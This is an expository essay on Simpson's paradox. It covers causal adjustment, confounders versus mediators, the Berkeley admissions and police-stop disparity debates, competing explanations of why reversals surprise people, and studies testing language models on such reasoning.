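p(B | do(f)) = p(B | do(g))

Suppose one prefers f to g on learning that B is true, and also on learning that B is false. If the choice between f and g does not affect the probability of B, one should also prefer f without knowing whether B is true. Let b be the probability of B. The expected value of f is b times its value if B is true, plus (1 − b) times its value if B is false. The expected value of g is an average with the same weights, and it is lower because g is worse in each case. A Simpson reversal can occur only if the weights for f and g differ.

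Both counterexamples break the condition, because choosing the treated bet raises the chance of drawing a man's file from 25 to 75 per cent, and buying the property changes the election. The choice of plant also breaks it, since the white variety makes a tall plant more likely. Lindley and Novick resolved the plant case differently, by observing that once a farmer knows a plant is tall, it is too late to choose its variety.

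Pearl adds that the principle still holds when individuals change groups, as long as the relative sizes of the groups stay the same. Without that condition, an act can raise the average in every group and leave the overall average unchanged. Suppose three people in one state score 4, 6 and 8 on a test, and two people in another score 1 and 3. If the person who scored 4 moves to the other state, the average rises from 6 to 7 in the first state and from 2 to about 2.7 in the second, although nobody's score has improved. Doctors see this when better detection moves mild cases from the "healthy" group to the "ill" group, which raises average survival in both groups without any better treatment.

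The cases must also not overlap, as Robert Aumann and two colleagues showed in 2006. In Neufeld and Horton's student example, anyone who knew that Kim was in class 1 would rather bet on science than on arts, and the same holds for class 2, but someone who picked Kim from the combined list should bet on arts. The bet doesn't affect which classes Kim is in, so the condition about causes holds and the reversal comes entirely from the overlap. Savage's own wording avoids this problem because it uses an event and its opposite, which cannot overlap.

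### Confounders and the back-door criterion

A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, as sex does if it affects both who gets a treatment and who survives. The usual way to deal with a confounder is to adjust for it, which means comparing treated and untreated people within each of its groups and then averaging the results using the same weights for both.

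Pearl's back-door criterion, published in 1993, gives a general test of which variables to adjust for. One first draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. For Simpson's patients the arrows run from sex to treatment, from sex to survival and from treatment to survival. A path is any chain of arrows connecting treatment and outcome, whichever way the arrows point. A path with an arrow pointing into the treatment is a back-door path, and it can make treatment and outcome go together even if the treatment does nothing. A set of variables is sufficient if

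- none of them is an effect of the treatment, and
- together they block every back-door path.

Adjusting for a common cause on a path blocks that path. For the patients, the only back-door path goes from treatment back to sex and on to survival, and sex is not an effect of the treatment, so it is enough to adjust for sex. In general, if the set Z passes the test, then

p(Y | do(X)) = the sum, over every value z of Z, of p(Y | X, z) × p(z)

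The weight p(z) is the share of group z in the whole population, where the ordinary overall rate uses its share among those who had X. Men are 20 of Simpson's 52 patients and women are 32, so

p(survive | do(treat)) = 8/13 × 20/52 + 12/27 × 32/52 = 0.510

p(survive | do(not treat)) = 4/7 × 20/52 + 2/5 × 32/52 = 0.466

If everybody were treated, about 51 per cent would survive, against 47 per cent if nobody were. A doctor should therefore treat a patient whether or not the doctor knows the patient's sex. In a hospital where half the patients are men, the figures would be 53 and 49 per cent.

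The calculation treats the observed rates as exact. Only 12 of Simpson's patients went untreated, and in a sample that small, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 17 percentage points in either direction. Adjusting removes the distortion from the mix of men and women, but it does not make a small sample more informative.

Splitting the data by a common effect opens a path that was blocked, the opposite of what splitting by a common cause does. Suppose someone tosses two coins and reports that at least one came up tails. If you then see that one coin shows heads, you know that the other shows tails, although neither coin influenced the other.

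This explains why Simpson preferred the combined table for the pack of cards that a baby had played with, but the separate tables for the patients. Pearl (2013) points out in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that dirt is a common effect of a card's colour and type. Sorting the cards by dirt therefore creates an association between colour and type that the full pack does not have.

Adjusting for something that happened before the treatment can bias the estimate of the treatment's effect, as a diagram by Pearl shows. The following example fits his diagram. Cautious people are more likely to have a check-up and to take a certain drug, but caution does not otherwise affect survival. People with a family history of illness are also more likely to have a check-up, and they survive less often. The check-up itself affects neither drug-taking nor survival. Among people who had a check-up, those who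 are not cautious are more likely to have a family history of illness, since something else must have brought them in. Drug-takers in that group are therefore less likely to have a family history, which makes the drug look better than it is. One should use the combined figures, even though the check-up came before the drug.

### Mediators

A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. Suppose we keep Simpson's numbers but relabel the men as patients whose blood pressure was low after the treatment period and the women as those whose blood pressure was high. High blood pressure is now more common among treated patients (27 of 40) than among untreated ones (5 of 12). If treatment was assigned at random, we should conclude that it raises blood pressure, which reduces survival, but also helps patients in some other way, and that the harm and the benefit cancel out.

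A patient who takes the treatment gets both its benefit and the harm it does by raising blood pressure, so the relevant figures are 50 per cent with it and 50 per cent without. Adjusting for blood pressure would again give 51 and 47 per cent, but would leave out that harm. The adjusted comparison could interest a doctor who has a second drug to keep blood pressure down, but it would be reliable only if nothing unrecorded influenced both blood pressure and survival.

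In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from a 1976 paper by Germund Hesslow, birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs the net effect on her risk, so the comparison should not hold pregnancy fixed. A chemist trying to make a safer pill may want to know the effect of the chemical alone.

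The data cannot show whether the third variable is a confounder or a mediator, because any table that could arise when sex influences treatment could also arise when treatment influences blood pressure. Telling them apart requires knowing that drugs change people's blood pressure but not their sex.

### Exchangeability

Lindley and Novick chose between the tables without mentioning causes. They treated inference as going from a set of observed cases to a new one, and relied on Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable in some property if our probabilities for that property would be the same however we reordered the cases. If we judge a new case exchangeable with many old ones, we can use the property's frequency among the old cases as the probability that the new case has it.

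For the patients, they suggested judging a new patient exchangeable in recovery with earlier patients of the same sex who had the same treatment. If the sex is unknown, we also need the probability that a new patient whom we treat is a man. The table gives 75 per cent for those already treated, but Lindley and Novick proposed judging that the decision to treat is unaffected by the unknown sex. Half of all 80 patients are men, so

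p(recover | treatment) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4

p(recover | no treatment) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5

For the plants, they judged yield and height together to be exchangeable among plants of the same variety. We can therefore use the totals directly, and these favour the white variety by 50 per cent to 40.

Lindley and Novick admitted that causation came close to what they were describing, but said the concept "does not seem to be well-defined". In *Simpson's Paradox: An Anatomy*, Pearl objected that their judgements of exchangeability rest on causal beliefs anyway. A patient's future blood pressure, like an unknown sex, cannot affect the doctor's decision if the doctor doesn't know it. But if we therefore treated blood pressure as independent of treatment, we would get the wrong answer. What matters is whether the treatment influences the third variable. Pearl also argued that a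 new patient is not exchangeable with the earlier patients as a group, because they chose their own treatment, whereas the doctor will choose the new patient's.

Pearl's objection seems right about which of the two tables to use. But exchangeability also covers whether a new case is sufficiently like the old ones, which a causal diagram of the old cases does not settle. A study that properly adjusted for every confounder may show that a drug helped hospital patients forty years ago, yet the drug may do little for someone today with a milder form of the disease.

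### Sex, department and admission

At Berkeley, department was probably a mediator. Whatever led women to apply to different departments from men came before the committees' decisions, and the choice of department then affected the chance of admission. If we want the total difference that an applicant's sex made, we should not hold department fixed. We should use the overall admission rates, which for the six largest departments were 45 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women.

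A complaint against an admissions committee concerns a narrower effect, which Pearl calls the natural direct effect. This is how much a person's chance of admission would change if the committee took the person to be of the other sex and everything else, including the department, stayed the same. Two of the weighted averages for Berkeley estimate this effect, one for the women and one for the men. With the departments the women chose, the average chance of admission is 30 per cent at either sex's admission rates. With the departments the men chose, it is 45 per cent at the men's rates and 52 per cent at the women's. On these estimates, being taken for a man would not have changed the average woman's chance, but being taken for a woman would have raised the average man's by 7 percentage points.

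The encyclopedia accepts this justification for comparing applicants within departments, though it notes a dispute over what it means for sex or race to be a cause. In practice, one can read a direct effect from the table only if no unrecorded variable influences both department choice and admission.

To see what such a variable could do, suppose that men and women in general are equally likely to have research experience, but that women without it tend to avoid one department. It receives applications from 100 men, of whom 50 have experience, and 100 women, of whom 80 do:

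| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| With research experience | 35 of 50 (70%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| Without research experience | 10 of 50 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| All applicants | 45 of 100 (45%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

The department admits men and women at the same rate, but it favours men by 15 percentage points among applicants with the same experience. Department is a common effect of sex and experience, so comparing people within it makes women look stronger on average than they are elsewhere, which hides the bias. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened at Berkeley. With different numbers, a hidden variable could also make a fair department look biased, so splitting by department can introduce one misleading comparison while correcting another.

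The direct effect is also the wrong measure if the unfairness lies outside the committees. If the university gave fewer places to some subjects because women chose them, the total difference would be closer to the right measure.

### Testing for discrimination by the police

Researchers have recently had much the same dispute about police stops. A benchmark test compares how often the police stop members of different groups after allowing for a legitimate reason for stops, such as crime rates. In 2019 Neil and Winship used an imaginary city with 100,000 Black and 100,000 white residents to show how such a test can mislead. In this city, 15,000 Black and 10,000 white residents commit crimes, and the police stop 10,000 Black and 5,000 white residents. Dividing stops by offenders gives 0.67 for Black residents and 0.5 for white residents, which suggests discrimination.

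But suppose that the police stop people only in public places, which 40,000 Black and 20,000 white residents use, and that they stop a quarter of each group there. They would then make the same number of stops without taking race into account. Neil and Winship concluded that one must choose the comparison carefully, but they denied that establishing discrimination requires causal inference.

Weinberger (2023), in *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police*, argues that the right way to compare police stops by race depends on why more Black residents use public places. If race is merely correlated with using them, we should compare people who use public places to the same extent. If past discrimination in mortgage lending pushed Black families into neighbourhoods where people spend more time outdoors, race influences stops through the use of public places.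 We could then measure the total effect of race, on the grounds that stopping people only in public is itself discriminatory, or the direct effect, by asking whether a Black person stopped in public would have been less likely to be stopped if white.

Neil and Winship define discrimination as treating people differently when they are "similarly situated", meaning alike in every respect but race. Weinberger replies that we still have to decide which respects are relevant, and that a disparity can always disappear or reverse when the data are split further, unless the comparison already includes every relevant characteristic. On this view, a difference in police stop rates is not evidence of discrimination without assumptions about what causes what.

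This may be too strict in practice, because people nearly always have some relevant background knowledge, and a large disparity will often be more likely if the police discriminate than if they do not. But that background knowledge then provides the causal assumptions Weinberger requires. The requirement matters in American courts, where a defendant who alleges discrimination must present evidence before gaining access to the police's records, and the police need not disclose how they choose whom to stop. Weinberger suggests letting the defence propose a causal model and the prosecution reply with its own. If the prosecution declined, the court would use the defence's model.

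Other tests also have difficulties. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) describes the "veil of darkness" test, which compares traffic stops before and after dark, when officers can't easily see a driver's race. It also describes outcome tests, which compare how often searches of different groups find something illegal. If searches of one group succeed less often, officers may be searching its members on weaker grounds. But suppose officers search everyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of carrying something illegal, and the people they search have an average chance of 12 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in another. The success rates then differ widely although the officers apply the same standard to both groups.

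Police records raise a further problem because they include only people whom officers chose to stop. According to *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo showed in 2020 that this biases estimates of discrimination after the stop. If officers stop white people only for serious reasons and Black people for trivial ones, equal use of force after a stop would not mean equal treatment.

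### When the causal structure is unknown

The observed rates are often enough for making predictions, without settling these questions, as long as new cases arise in the same way as the old ones. Someone who has to act without knowing the causes can start by working out which action would be best under each plausible causal diagram.

With Simpson's numbers, the treatment raises survival by about 4 points if the third variable is a confounder, and makes no difference if it is a mediator or a common effect. The treatment is not harmful in any of these cases, so if it is cheap and has no other drawbacks, one can use it without deciding between them. With Lindley and Novick's numbers, the treatment lowers recovery by 10 points if the third variable is a confounder and raises recovery by 10 points if it is a mediator. If these are the only possibilities, one should use the treatment only if the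 variable is more likely to be a mediator than a confounder.

Some causal facts are easy to establish, such as that a person's sex at birth is not an effect of a treatment given at fifty. It is harder to account for variables that nobody has thought of. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, but lower grades in every age group. The smokers' grades are higher again when parents' income is taken into account as well as age. Further variables could reverse the result, so one should adjust for a variable when there is reason to think it lies on a back-door path, rather than adjusting for everything in the data set.

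It also helps to ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, apply it to racial disparities in the police use of force, where the usual estimates rely on several assumptions, including that officers do not discriminate in whom they would stop. A conclusion deserves more trust if it would still hold when that assumption is far from true.

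Where possible, the best remedy is to assign the treatment at random, because then no variable can influence both the treatment and the outcome. Lindley and Novick thought that a careful experimenter could in principle do without random assignment, but they still valued it because other people would also believe that the allocation was unrelated to the patients' sex or anything else. They noted that scientists look at a random allocation before using it and discard one that happens to put a treatment in a straight line across a field.

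An experimenter cannot assign sex or race at random, but can send out identical applications and randomly choose whether each has a man's or a woman's name. The difference in responses measures the direct effect of the name, since qualifications and department are held fixed. It does not show why men and women apply to different departments.

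## Why people expect that reversals cannot happen

Hammel could not reconcile Berkeley's campus totals with its departmental figures until Bickel told him they did not conflict. Pearl distinguishes Simpson's reversal, which is a matter of arithmetic, from Simpson's paradox, which is the surprise and disbelief people feel when they see it. To explain the surprise, philosophers and statisticians have suggested that people expect a pattern that holds in every group to hold in the total because they read the figures as causes and effects, expect ratios to combine as sums do, or confuse two meanings of "raises the probability".

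### Reading the figures causally

A drug cannot lower the recovery rates of both men and women and yet raise the rate for patients as a whole, unless taking it changes the proportions of men and women. This follows from the causal version of the sure-thing principle. Pearl thinks that people who see a Simpson reversal imagine such a drug and rightly judge it impossible, but they mistake an association in the data for an effect of the drug.

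Pearl has two main reasons for preferring this explanation to an arithmetic mistake. First, a few counterexamples usually correct beginners' mistakes in probability, such as expecting the average of a product to equal the product of the averages, but Simpson's reversal has fascinated statisticians and philosophers for more than a century. Second, people change their minds about which table is sensible when the story changes but the numbers stay the same, as Simpson did with the patients and the playing cards. Pearl's back-door criterion, which depends only on the causal story, selects the table that people find sensible.

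The long fascination with Simpson's paradox is weak evidence that causal reasoning explains people's surprise. Only about 1 in 60 randomly generated tables contains a reversal, so people who expect groups and totals to agree will seldom be wrong, and experience will do little to correct their expectation. Specialists may also keep returning to the subject because it matters in medicine and law. The point about stories is stronger, but it concerns how people choose a table once they know about the reversal. They could use causal knowledge to choose and still have been surprised for some other reason.

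Berkeley is a harder case for Pearl's explanation. An applicant's sex probably influenced the choice of department, so the sure-thing principle does not rule out a reversal, yet people find the figures surprising. Pearl could reply that people overlook this influence, or that they are thinking only of how committees treat applicants. Both replies are plausible, but each adds an assumption about what people are thinking.

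### Marbles in two bags

In *The logic of Simpson's paradox*, Bandyopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2011) rejected Pearl's explanation and proposed one that does not appeal to causation. Members of the group later developed this explanation in Bandyopadhyay, Raghavan and colleagues (2015), *Truths about Simpson's Paradox*. They think people rely on a false rule, which they call the collapsibility principle, that if one ratio is higher than another in every part, it is also higher in the whole.

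Their main evidence is an example that they credit to John G. Bennett. Two bags contain big and small marbles, each of which is red or blue:

| | Bag 1 | Bag 2 | Both bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big marbles | 180 of 200 are red (90%) | 100 of 300 are red (33%) | 280 of 500 are red (56%) |
| Small marbles | 480 of 600 are red (80%) | 10 of 100 are red (10%) | 490 of 700 are red (70%) |

In each of two bags, big marbles are more often red than small ones. If we pour both bags into a box, the small marbles can be red more often than the big ones. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that this reversal is as surprising as the medical examples, although neither the bag nor the size of a marble causes its colour.

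A commentator at a conference objected that one can always find a causal story, for example that blue marbles break more often because their material is more brittle. The authors replied that such a story explains how the marbles came to have these proportions, not why the proportions surprise us. That seems right, but a note to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry raises a subtler doubt about such examples. Sorting objects into containers before drawing from one of them can have the same effect on the probabilities as an intervention.

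Suppose we toss a coin to choose a bag, then draw one of its big marbles or one of its small ones. The chance of red is 62 per cent for a big marble and 45 per cent for a small one, so there is no reversal. People who picture drawing this way would be right to expect big marbles to be red more often, but wrong to apply that result to the box, where most of the small marbles come from the redder bag. The marble example may therefore involve more causal thinking than it appears to.

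The 2015 paper also suggests that people trust the false rule because it looks like a rule of elementary algebra: if x₁ is greater than y₁ and x₂ is greater than y₂, then x₁ + x₂ is greater than y₁ + y₂. This is true of the marble percentages, since 90 + 33 is greater than 80 + 10. But the percentages for the box are averages of the percentages for the bags, not sums, and the weights are different for big and small marbles.

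The false rule also looks like proof by cases, by which one would conclude that being a woman gives a better chance in the two departments together because it does in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Bandyopadhyay and his colleagues for not identifying any valid reasoning that people are misapplying. These two comparisons partly answer that criticism, although they are offered only as a suggestion about why people use the rule.

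### Two meanings of "raises the probability"

The encyclopedia also describes an explanation that the philosopher Branden Fitelson proposed in 2017, which relies on two readings of a statement about evidence. "Treatment helps women" is true of Simpson's patients on the suppositional reading, which compares treated women with untreated women, but false on the conjunctive reading, which compares treated women with patients in general. A reversal is impossible when the conjunctive reading holds in every group. Fitelson thinks people hear the statement in the suppositional sense, shift to the conjunctive one, and then draw a conclusion that would be correct if the conjunctive one were true.

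This explanation does not rely on causes, so it covers Berkeley and the marbles as well as the patients. It also shows why the confusion is natural. The two readings are equivalent if "supports" means "makes highly probable", and differ only if it means "makes more probable than before".

The confusion is more likely when people have no numbers in front of them. The marble table shows that most marbles are red, but only a third of the big marbles in bag 2 are. Someone who sees this is unlikely to believe that a big marble from bag 2 is more likely to be red than marbles in general. If the reversal still surprises them, Fitelson's explanation does not easily account for their surprise.

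### A survey of 106 students

In *Simpson's Paradox and Causality*, Bandyopadhyay, Greenwood and colleagues report testing students during a one-hour class. One question described a district with two high schools, each with a higher graduation rate for girls than for boys, and asked whether the rate for girls must also be higher in the district as a whole. The other put the same problem in symbols, asking whether f₁/F₁ > m₁/M₁ and f₂/F₂ > m₂/M₂ together imply (f₁ + f₂)/(F₁ + F₂) > (m₁ + m₂)/(M₁ + M₂).

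The students could answer that the first rate was higher, that it was lower, that the two were equal, or that there was not enough information. The last answer is correct. They received the questions on separate pages at different times, and neighbours received them in a different order. The survey also included irrelevant questions, such as whether there is life on Mars, to hide its purpose.

| | Chose "higher" (wrong) | Chose "not enough information" (right) |
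|---|---|---|
| Question in words | 83% | 12% |
| Question in symbols | 57% | 29% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia attaches the 12 per cent to the version in symbols, but it belongs to the version in words.

More than half the students made the mistake even when the question was in bare symbols, with no causes or ambiguous sentences. This is the best evidence that a false belief about ratios can produce the expectation by itself. But 26 per cent more of the students made it when the question was in words, a difference too large to put down to chance. The words may have added to the error, perhaps by suggesting a causal reading or through the confusion that Fitelson describes. The paper also mentions the possibility that students who are afraid of mathematics choose the correct answer, "not enough information", as an easy way out. In that case the results with symbols would make students look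 better at reasoning than they are.

The survey also cannot separate people who think a reversal is impossible from people who think it unlikely. Taken strictly, "Does it follow?" is about proof, but in conversation it can mean "should one expect it?" Without information about the sizes of the schools, it is a sensible default to expect girls to have the higher rate in the district. Some of the 83 per cent may therefore have reasoned well but answered a different question from the one intended.

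### Learning about three variables

Other psychologists have studied how people handle the third variable, such as sex in Simpson's example or department at Berkeley. The encyclopedia reports that Fiedler, Walther, Freytag and Nickel found in 2003 that people have difficulty reasoning about three variables at once. Participants failed to take proper account of the third variable even when given obvious cues that it mattered. Schaller's 1992 work and a 1995 study by Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that statistical training, strong motivation and a causal model of the situation help.

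Causal models help people, which fits Pearl's view that they reason more naturally about causes than about proportions. Training also helps, which fits the view that people make mistakes about ratios. These results do not settle why reversals surprise people, because failing to use a third variable is a different mistake from expecting that reversals cannot happen. Someone who ignores sex will accept the overall recovery rates without being surprised.

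People also depart from the standard rules for defaults. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) reports that experiments by Elio and Pelletier from 1993 onwards found that people often hesitate to apply a default to an individual known to break another. For example, if dogs typically have four legs and typically have hair, most default logics let us conclude that a three-legged dog has hair. Someone who hesitates may be treating one exception as a sign of others. That is a reasonable precaution when exceptions tend to go together, so such results do not show that people reason badly.

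### Language models

Researchers have tested language models, which learn from text that people write, on similar problems. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 15 kinds of causal inference problem. For Simpson's paradox, they simulated five data sets with reversals, such as a drug that appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. The easiest version of the question names the variable to adjust for and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

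Another model graded the answers, and its marks were close to those of three statisticians on a sample of 150. The authors report a joint score for Simpson's paradox and Berkson's paradox, in which selecting cases by a common effect creates a false association. Models that answered directly from the data scored between 14 and 41 per cent. When they could write code to analyse the data, the best score rose to 62 per cent. Hints made a large difference. Across all 15 kinds of problem, the best model's score without code fell from 61 per cent on the easiest questions to 18 per cent on the hardest.

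The same study also found the opposite error. When shown real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether they revealed a bias towards men, every model tested either blamed bias or invoked Simpson's paradox. But women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields, and no field showed statistically significant evidence of bias. The models apparently associated the paradox with a familiar kind of story and did not check whether the numbers fitted it.

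Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The patterns include preferring the rule about penguins to the rule about birds, but they do not include the Or rule. One pattern comes close to reasoning by cases: a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican is politically active whether he is a dove or a hawk. Several of the strongest models did well on many of the patterns. But among models that scored above 75 per cent without being asked to reason step by step, asking them to do so lowered accuracy by about 11 per cent on average.

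Most of the models also failed to distinguish tentative conclusions from strict ones, or treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly". The second mistake would make proof by cases look valid for defaults, because proof by cases is valid for statements without exceptions. People who make this mistake would have the same reason to accept the Or rule.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The scores are also only indirect evidence about people, since a model can make the same mistake as a person for a different reason.

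### An experiment to separate the explanations

The three explanations are hard to test against one another because causal and statistical facts usually go together. If a treatment does not affect sex, people may assume that sex and treatment are also uncorrelated, and a reversal is impossible when they are uncorrelated. Their surprise at a reversal could therefore come from a causal belief or a statistical one.

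One way round this is to give people the success rates within two groups, ask what they expect of the total, and vary how the question is put. Some people would read that the groups are men and women, and others that they are patients whose blood pressure the treatment has raised or lowered. Some would read the ordinary wording, and others a sentence that names the comparison, such as "treated women did better than untreated women, though not necessarily better than patients in general". The explanations predict different results:

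| Explanation | Blood pressure in place of sex | Wording that names the comparison | Symbols without a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read the figures causally | Fewer errors | No change | Few errors |
| People expect ratios to combine | No change | No change | Many errors |
| People confuse two meanings | No change | Fewer errors | Few errors |

The student survey is relevant to the last column, and its 57 per cent error rate favours the explanation based on ratios, which currently has the best direct support. The other two explanations could still account for some of the extra errors when the problem is stated in words, and different people may make the mistake for different reasons. The answer options should also let people distinguish "must be higher" from "is probably higher", which the survey did not.

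Fitelson suggests testing the causal explanation with a treatment that slightly influences the grouping variable, so that Pearl's principle no longer strictly applies. He conjectures that a reversal would still seem paradoxical. If so, the causal explanation would be incomplete, though Pearl could answer that people ignore influences that small.

Neufeld and Horton's example of two classes would make a useful addition. Experimenters could tell people that 60 per cent of the students in each class study science, and ask how many of the students who take at least one of the classes do. The question involves no treatment and no comparison between rivals, so neither a causal reading nor Fitelson's confusion gives people a reason to answer "60 per cent" or "most of them". If they still answer that way after a reminder that some students take both classes, they are probably relying on a general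 habit of reasoning by cases.
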